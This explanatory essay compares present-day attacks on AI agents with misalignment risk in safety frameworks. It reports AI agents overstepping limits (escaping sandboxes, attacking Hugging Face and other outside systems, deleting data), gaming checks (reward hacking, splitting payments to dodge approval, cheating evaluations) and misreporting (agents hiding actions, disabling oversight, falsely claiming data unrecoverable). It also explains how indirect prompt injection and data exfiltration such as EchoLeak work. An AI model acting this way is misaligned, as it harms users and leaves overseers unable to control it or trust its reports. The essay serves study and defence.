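# Weighing present-day security threats against long-term misalignment in AI safety frameworks

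## What are the two kinds of risk, and why do they compete?

AI safety frameworks are documents that set out how organisations should find and limit the harm that AI systems can do. Some are standards, in which a public or industry body publishes practices that many organisations can follow or choose to be checked against. Others are frontier safety frameworks, in which a single AI developer states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts.

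Both kinds of document have to address two risks. The first is everyday security. People already attack AI systems, and the systems already cause accidental damage with the access their owners gave them. The second is misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. If a more capable system were misaligned, people could become unable to correct or stop it. Writers often call the attacks "near-term" and misalignment "long-term", then argue about which deserves more money and attention.

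### One assistant, three failures

Much of the present concern is about AI agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this software scaffolding in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, says in its guide *Agentic AI* (2025) that an agent typically plans its own steps, keeps a memory of earlier ones and uses tools. An agent can mislead its user, as a chatbot that only answers questions can, but it can also take harmful actions such as spending the user's money.

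Suppose a small firm has an AI office assistant that reads the firm's email and can make payments from the firm's bank account. The owner has told it to pay suppliers' invoices, get a manager's approval for any payment above £5,000, and make sure no invoice is overdue at the end of the month.

Suppose an attacker sends the firm an email that looks like a routine message from a supplier but contains a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to send £4,000 to a new account. The assistant opens the email, as it should, and makes the payment. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. It is indirect when the material is a web page, email or file. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agent designs generally combine the developer's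 trusted instructions and the data for the task into one input, so the model has no clear boundary between its owner's instructions and the text of an email. The attacker doesn't need access to the bank account because the assistant already has it. OWASP uses an older security term, "confused deputy", for a program that has more privileges than the person who tricks it.

The assistant can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose the owner writes "clear the March invoices", meaning that the assistant should archive the emails, and the assistant instead pays all the invoices, including two that the owner was disputing by phone. This is tool misuse, which means harm done through an agent's legitimate tools and permissions. Something similar seems to have happened in December 2025, when a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache and it deleted the entire drive, according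 to *OWASP ASI02*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI. The term covers attacks as well as errors. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, which summarizes OWASP's definition, lists ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as causes. The £4,000 payment to the attacker was therefore also tool misuse, brought about by prompt injection.

Misalignment, by contrast, can occur without an attacker. An invoice for £12,000 falls due on the last day of the month, and the manager is on holiday. The assistant splits the bill into three payments of £4,000, none of which needs approval. The supplier gets paid and the assistant meets its target. The assistant did not misread its instructions, but it pursued the owner's goal by means the owner would have forbidden. If it had met the target by editing the due dates in the accounts, the failure would have been reward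 hacking, a form of misalignment in which a system meets a task's measured goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which such behaviour can arise. The stated goal may be a poor stand-in for what people want, as "no overdue invoices" would be for a well-run accounts office. In one experiment they cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Alternatively, a model may learn the wrong goal from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

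The owner can still find the split payments in the bank statement and switch the assistant off, so none of this amounts to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They name three conditions: the system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

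### Who or what is the adversary?

Security specialists define their subject by three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information in a system. Integrity means nobody can alter the data, or make the system act, without authority. Availability means users can get to the system and its data when they need them. If the hidden line in the email had been a request for the payroll file, the firm would have lost confidentiality. The payment to the attacker violated integrity, and so did the split payments, which bypassed a rule about who may approve what. The deleted drive was a loss of availability. Because these properties describe the damage and not who or what caused it, NIST's request can count an uncompromised but misaligned model as a security risk.

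However, the right defence depends heavily on the cause. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) attribute the two professions' different habits to their assumptions about adversaries. Safety engineers have mostly studied accidents, whose frequency they can estimate from past data. Security engineers plan for the worst case because they assume an opponent who looks for the weakest point and changes tactics when a defence improves. A failure that would occur by accident once in a million runs may occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger. The firm would therefore want to know how often the assistant misunderstands instructions when assessing errors like the mistaken March payments, but an average failure rate would be of little use in assessing attacks like the hidden email.

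The split payments fit neither habit well. No outsider is involved, and a better filter on incoming email would change nothing, because the model itself is the source of the harm. The behaviour isn't random either, since the assistant may well do the same thing whenever the approval rule would keep it from reaching the target. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind suggest that developers treat a possibly misaligned model as they would an untrusted insider, an employee with a pass to the building whose access and activity the employer limits and logs.

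Their paper divides the risks from AI into four areas, largely according to which party, if any, has bad intent:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A dishonest clerk might have the office assistant write fraudulent invoices to other firms.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
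- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and no change to a single one of them would have prevented it. Thousands of firms' assistants might all delay payment to the same supplier on the strength of one rumour, and bankrupt it.

The distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use in a broad technical sense. A system "knows" a reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. The office assistant's instructions included the approval limit, so splitting the bill counts as misalignment. Paying the two suppliers was a mistake, because the owner's dispute with them took place by telephone and the assistant could not have known about it.

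The hidden email is harder to classify because misuse, in this scheme, requires a hostile user, and here the user is the victim. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds a category for third-party attacks, which includes prompt injection in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The institute assigns this category to the team that works against misuse. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their four areas are exclusive or exhaustive, and they expect many real cases to be mixtures.

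They also limit their plan to severe harm, meaning harm large enough to injure humanity significantly, and exclude anything that happens regularly. A £4,000 fraud is far too small to count. For ordinary risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages, observing what goes wrong and then tightening the safeguards. They consider that approach inadequate for severe risks, since the first failure might be the catastrophe, and argue for taking precautions on limited evidence. A framework that covers both kinds of risk therefore needs two different rules for how much evidence to require before acting.

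### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" make the choice between risks look simpler than it is. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers had used the terms and found that they combine four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI system is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain the evidence is, and how extreme the harm might be. "Near-term" suggests a present-day system with immediate, well-understood effects, and "long-term" suggests the reverse on every dimension, but actual cases don't fit these two categories so neatly.

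Current AI systems can cause harm that lies largely in the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone point to injustices that algorithmic systems already perpetuate. A lender's scoring program, for example, doesn't need advanced capabilities to turn down applicants from a minority group, and the resulting inequality may last for generations.

Severity varies just as much within a single kind of attack. In NIST's hijacking tests, one hidden instruction made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another told it to email out the five largest files in the user's cloud storage, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Both are present-day prompt injection, and a framework that grouped them as "near-term" would not show how much either matters.

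Evidence is strong for some claims about misalignment and weak for others. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" in experiments have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. Outside the laboratory, misaligned behaviour by AI agents was itself a security breach in July 2026. That February, Bengio and colleagues had judged the evidence insufficient to tell whether such behaviour would grow into loss of control. By comparison, models' vulnerability to prompt injection is about as well established as anything in the field. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each.

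An AI system doesn't have to be very advanced to be misaligned. The agent that ran to the wrong place for its coin was misaligned, though it could do little except play a simple game. Loss of control would take far more capability, including long-range planning and the ability to evade oversight, so it probably requires very advanced AI.

Confusing these dimensions can obscure what people disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a 2016 dispute in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not close and so not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never assumed that it was close. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and tractable the problem was to work on at the time, but the argument over dates hid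 this. People may also share a priority for different reasons. One researcher might work on present harms because advanced AI seems far off, and another because people alive today have the stronger moral claim. News of faster AI progress should make the first researcher reconsider but might not affect the second.

### What has to be divided

Even with clearer terms, the two kinds of risk compete for limited resources, most plainly for skilled staff. At AISI, the Safeguards Analysis team works on prompt injection and the Control and Alignment teams work on loss of control. The institute was recruiting research scientists and engineers for all of these teams at once, and a researcher who joins one is not available to the others. Grant money is divided along similar lines. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research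 on securing them against adversaries, while a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme funded that research.

Evaluation takes time as well as people, and better tests take more of both. NIST staff spent several days repairing and extending one public test suite before they could measure what they wanted. They then tried each of five attacks 25 times, because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% within 25, so a single-attempt test would have understated the danger from a persistent attacker. Tests for misalignment take a lot of work for another reason. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so an evaluator who wants to see normal behaviour has to build a setting realistic enough to pass for real work.

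These trials and the monitors that watch deployed agents use computing power that a developer could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. Shah and colleagues propose saving compute by having a monitor that uses little of it screen everything and pass only suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable monitor that uses more, but someone still has to decide what the first monitor looks for.

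A standard can be any length, but space in it is still scarce because readers will only read so much, so authors cut material. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is limited to ten entries. It ranks goal hijack, which includes hidden prompts, first and tool misuse second. "Rogue agents", its heading for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, is tenth, and a security team with time for only three entries will probably never reach it. Bengio and colleagues cut in the other direction when they narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

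Political attention may be the hardest of these to share. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that critics of work on advanced AI have called it a distraction from real problems, while some on the other side hold that their problems are far more important than any nearer-term ones. The dispute extends to the purpose of public bodies. When the United States set up an AI safety institute within NIST, members of an advisory panel disagreed over how broadly to define "AI safety". Qi and colleagues describe how a concern can drop out of policy without anyone deciding to exclude it. If academics call for "AI safety" rules and assume that includes security, policymakers who are used to separating the two may read the phrase narrowly and produce rules that leave out attackers altogether.

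## How serious are prompt injection and tool misuse today?

How much money and attention these attacks deserve depends on how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Researchers have measured success rates in some detail, but damage is harder to establish because tests show only what an attacker could do, and victims don't notice a well-made attack.

### Why nobody has fixed prompt injection

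The office assistant could follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's email because the owner's instructions and the email reach the model as one input. Software splits that input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates each new token based on all the tokens before it. This procedure doesn't separate commands from text that the model should only read.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 because many colleagues with experience of website security assumed that prompt injection was like SQL injection, a flaw that security specialists have known about for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A shop's website might build an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the search box. A visitor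 who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can then change the command, and may be able to copy or alter the whole database.

Programmers can fix SQL injection completely by using parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. The database never treats that value as a command, however the visitor words it.

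A prompt has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give the owner's instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or run a detector that looks for attacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but points out that they all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. A filter that blocks known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

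The size of that risk depends on what the model can do. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV might trick a recruiter's screening program into recommending an interview. When a model can use tools, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to those tools and will do the worst they allow. For the small firm, that means assuming a stranger controls its mailbox and bank account. David C therefore puts more weight on limiting the assistant's actions with ordinary software than on trying to keep malicious text away from the model. One such limit is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its task needs.

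SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL databases but few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that organisations will repeat this pattern by building generative AI into most of their applications before dealing with prompt injection.

### What independent tests have found

NIST's hijacking tests in January 2025 showed how much the results depend on who writes the attacks. Staff used AgentDojo, a public test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. A hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

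The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST staff and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and testing them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those. The 11% therefore measured how well the model resisted attacks that were already public.

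The later public competition, in which attackers beat all 13 models at least once, involved far more people. The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with a prize fund of $40,000, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made nearly 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with agents that wrote code, and 8 with agents that operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

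In each scenario, the participant could insert text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed a particular harmful action and gave the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. In one case, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the attacker aimed to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A user would struggle to notice this kind of tool misuse, since marking emails as read is a normal part of the assistant's job.

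Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding a preliminary round of 4 scenarios, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the other 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack. Resistance seemed to depend more on which company's model family it belonged to.

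The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of those that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. An attacker who finds a way past the best-defended model can probably use it against most of the others.

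These rates overstate the danger in one respect, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn of conversation. However, the rates also count every failed attempt by participants of widely varying skill, so they are not comparable with NIST's 81%, which was the success rate of one finished attack. Attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model at least half the time when the researchers reran them. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is closer to the chance that a new attempt will succeed than to the chance that a proven attack will work again.

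### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. Readers can follow one company's results through the year in Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat reported the February results, *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the April card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers July.

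| Model and month | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Computer use, one attempt | 0.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Web browsing, 148 tests | 0.68%, or 0% with added safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
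| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The success rate of a single prompt injection attempt against computer use fell about fortyfold between February and April. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included, but the company added that, in at least some circumstances, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

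The setting can matter as much as the model. Attackers usually beat Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts when it was using a computer, but it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. Either figure alone would give a buyer the wrong idea of the product.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that the problem is solved. If the true success rate were 2%, 129 independent tests would still have about a 7% chance of producing no successful attacks. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own model. NIST's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how quickly a low rate can rise when someone writes attacks for a specific target. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

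### Why a low rate may not protect anyone

An attacker can try many times, because sending a few hundred emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 39% within 100, and more than 99% within 919. At the highest rate, 8.5%, the chance passes 99% after 52 attempts.

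Real attempts are not independent. If they were, the February rate of 17.8% on one attempt would imply near-certain success within 200, but the measured rate was 78.6%. This is probably because the average combines easy scenarios with hard ones. Attackers beat the easy ones in the first few attempts, while some of the hard ones hold out however many times they repeat the attack. The formula therefore overstates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps trying the same thing on a well-defended task.

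It can be too optimistic when the attacker learns from failed attempts. Someone who wants to rob the small firm could buy the same assistant, fail hundreds of times in private and send the firm only the attack that works. David C recommends that organisations watch for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine their methods, but here all the failures would have happened on the attacker's own machine.

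An attacker can also target many firms once each. If 10,000 firms used the assistant and a fraudulent email worked on 0.5% of them, 50 firms would each pay out £4,000, or £200,000 in total. This expected loss doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. Dziemian and colleagues similarly point out that even a low success rate can matter in legitimate use, because an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day.

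### Demonstrated flaws and confirmed losses

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, showed that prompt injection could steal data from a widely used office product. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files. The instructions then caused Copilot to put some of the confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would request the image automatically, which would send the data to the attacker.

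Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such a theft was possible, though it provides no evidence that one took place.

In a real attack in February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline, a coding assistant. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours, and it installed a second AI agent on their computers without their permission. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how an attacker could use text in a bug report's title to hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, and then obtain the publishing credentials. The thief appears to have used this method. The harm was limited because the second agent was a legitimate program, but the same access could have been used to distribute malicious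 software.

Some confirmed losses from tool misuse involved no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin was able to restore the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. In December 2025, a Google coding assistant deleted a developer's drive. Such accidents are probably easier to count than successful prompt injections, because owners quickly notice missing data.

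A successful injection can be much less visible. Most agents log their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Confirmed cases are therefore a poor guide to the total, and their small number doesn't establish whether the damage is large or small.

### Attacks made with AI are a different problem

News reports often discuss attacks on AI agents together with attacks that criminals carry out using AI. The NCSC's finding of 24 November 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns the second kind. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model carry out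 a hacking attempt. Developers originally made these frameworks for authorised security tests, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

According to the centre, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would have lacked. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent can search exhaustively for a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, and find in minutes something that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, though Martin notes the centre's warning that future ones may be stealthier. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

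That conclusion doesn't apply to prompt injection. In an AI-assisted attack, the attacker uses AI, and the victim may not. Prompt injection targets the victim's own AI agent, and the attacker may need nothing more advanced than an email account. An organisation can change an exposed password or patch a server, but David C, at the same centre, doubts that prompt injection will ever have a comparable fix. The small firm could follow all the usual advice, stop most AI-assisted break-ins and still have its assistant send £4,000 to a stranger. Limiting the assistant's access would reduce the possible loss but wouldn't remove the flaw.

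The November finding also describes one autumn's attacks and is not a forecast. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk and expose fewer systems to the internet.

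Prompt injection and tool misuse can occur together when defenders use AI agents to check whether third-party code is safe. The agent has to read the code, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. The AI Now Institute has demonstrated an exploit in which code under inspection hijacks the agent and gives the attacker a way into the user's system. The institute warns that the United States is adopting AI-enabled defensive tools across its intelligence and defence agencies while this weakness remains.

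## Is misalignment still a long-term risk?

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked other organisations' systems without being told to, while trying to pass tests. That made misalignment a present security problem. People who have studied these incidents disagree on how much they reveal about the long-term risk of losing control of AI systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

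*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how its own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. The agents ran on isolated computers called sandboxes and should have had no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in public products to see what the models could do.

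Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That estimate appears in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

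Agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store inside OpenAI's network. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Flaws in the same store let them reach the internet, where one agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. An unreleased research model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.

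Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in to learn how to fool a scorer. Early accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the correct codes within hours of setting up their message board. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would check how they had obtained each code. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found this motive in 97 of them. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting their answers days earlier.

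Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and a few withdrew, but such doubts very rarely changed what an agent did. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its instructions but carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person. However, they had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the records.

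OpenAI names four causes. A primary one was reward hacking. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. They communicated without permission, which OpenAI believes they learned from training that taught models to work in teams. They also adopted goals from one another. When one agent hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's servers, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. This weakness is similar to the one behind prompt injection, because the agent obeyed text it found in a place where others could write, but here another agent wrote the text and no criminal was involved.

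OpenAI also stresses that the conditions were unusual. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company had software that monitors models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI still calls the incident a "warning shot".

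### Nineteen actions at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had run a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

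Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These samples are small, and one agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent also hid instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read and follow them. This was prompt injection by a misaligned agent, so if a framework had assigned the two risks to separate teams, it would have been hard to decide which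 team should respond.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these had not escaped. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, a choice it had made for earlier models and not revisited in time. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In a number of runs it had misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed to be told.

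AISI doesn't think the misconfiguration fully explains what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. But it acknowledges that the events were few, that the conditions were very specific, and that the agents' records contain mixed evidence about whether they thought the people they were deceiving were real or part of a fictional test.

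### Misbehaviour in other tests and in ordinary use

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that summer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, an internal research model attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

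Cheating without a break-in is much more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

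GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and even Google's two models differ widely. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in capable models, and developers can probably reduce it a good deal. However, these rates come from scenarios Gray Swan chose, so a firm shouldn't expect the same percentages in its own work.

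*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses social media posts to study scheming in everyday AI use. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but its "scheming-related" incidents are a much broader category, because they can involve only misalignment or only concealment. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model filtered these down to 183,420 posts, and a second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the strength of their evidence from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5, all dating from October 2025 to March 2026.

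Most of the 698 only just qualified. Of these, 516 scored 5, which can mean that the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. Another 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The 8 went to an agent that had offered code to a widely used software project and, when the maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that screenshots can be fake and that their sample doesn't represent AI use in general, because X attracts technology professionals and people there report what is dramatic. They also don't know how many conversations passed without incident, so 698 out of 183,420 is not a rate of misbehaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Models may have become more prone to misbehave, but people may also have used more agents or become better at documenting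 what the agents did.

The most basic difficulty is distinguishing scheming from error. The dataset includes the Google coding assistant that deleted a developer's drive in December 2025, although the researchers themselves describe that agent as having misinterpreted its instructions. They told the scoring model to assume an error when in doubt, but concede that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred. The study is good evidence that behaviour once confined to experiments now occurs in real use, but weak evidence of how often it occurs.

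### Early form or engineering fault?

Some writers see July's incidents as early forms of the failure that could end in loss of control. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The case for this view begins with training, which rewards a model for measured success and so can also reward cheating that the measurement misses. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more frequent during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then reinforced them. Severe forms of unauthorised communication also increased, and the agents carried these habits into the test.

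A model that learns to cheat in training could also start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* covers a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model in coding environments where it could cheat. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, none of which Anthropic had trained it to do.

Theorists have long expected a system with almost any goal to find access, information and money useful. Of the 100 agents in the analysis of the Hugging Face attack, 66 showed a broad interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure beyond what their own task required. The problem does not clearly fade as models improve. When AISI simulated hacking tests in September, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain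 attacks in simulations*, 2026).

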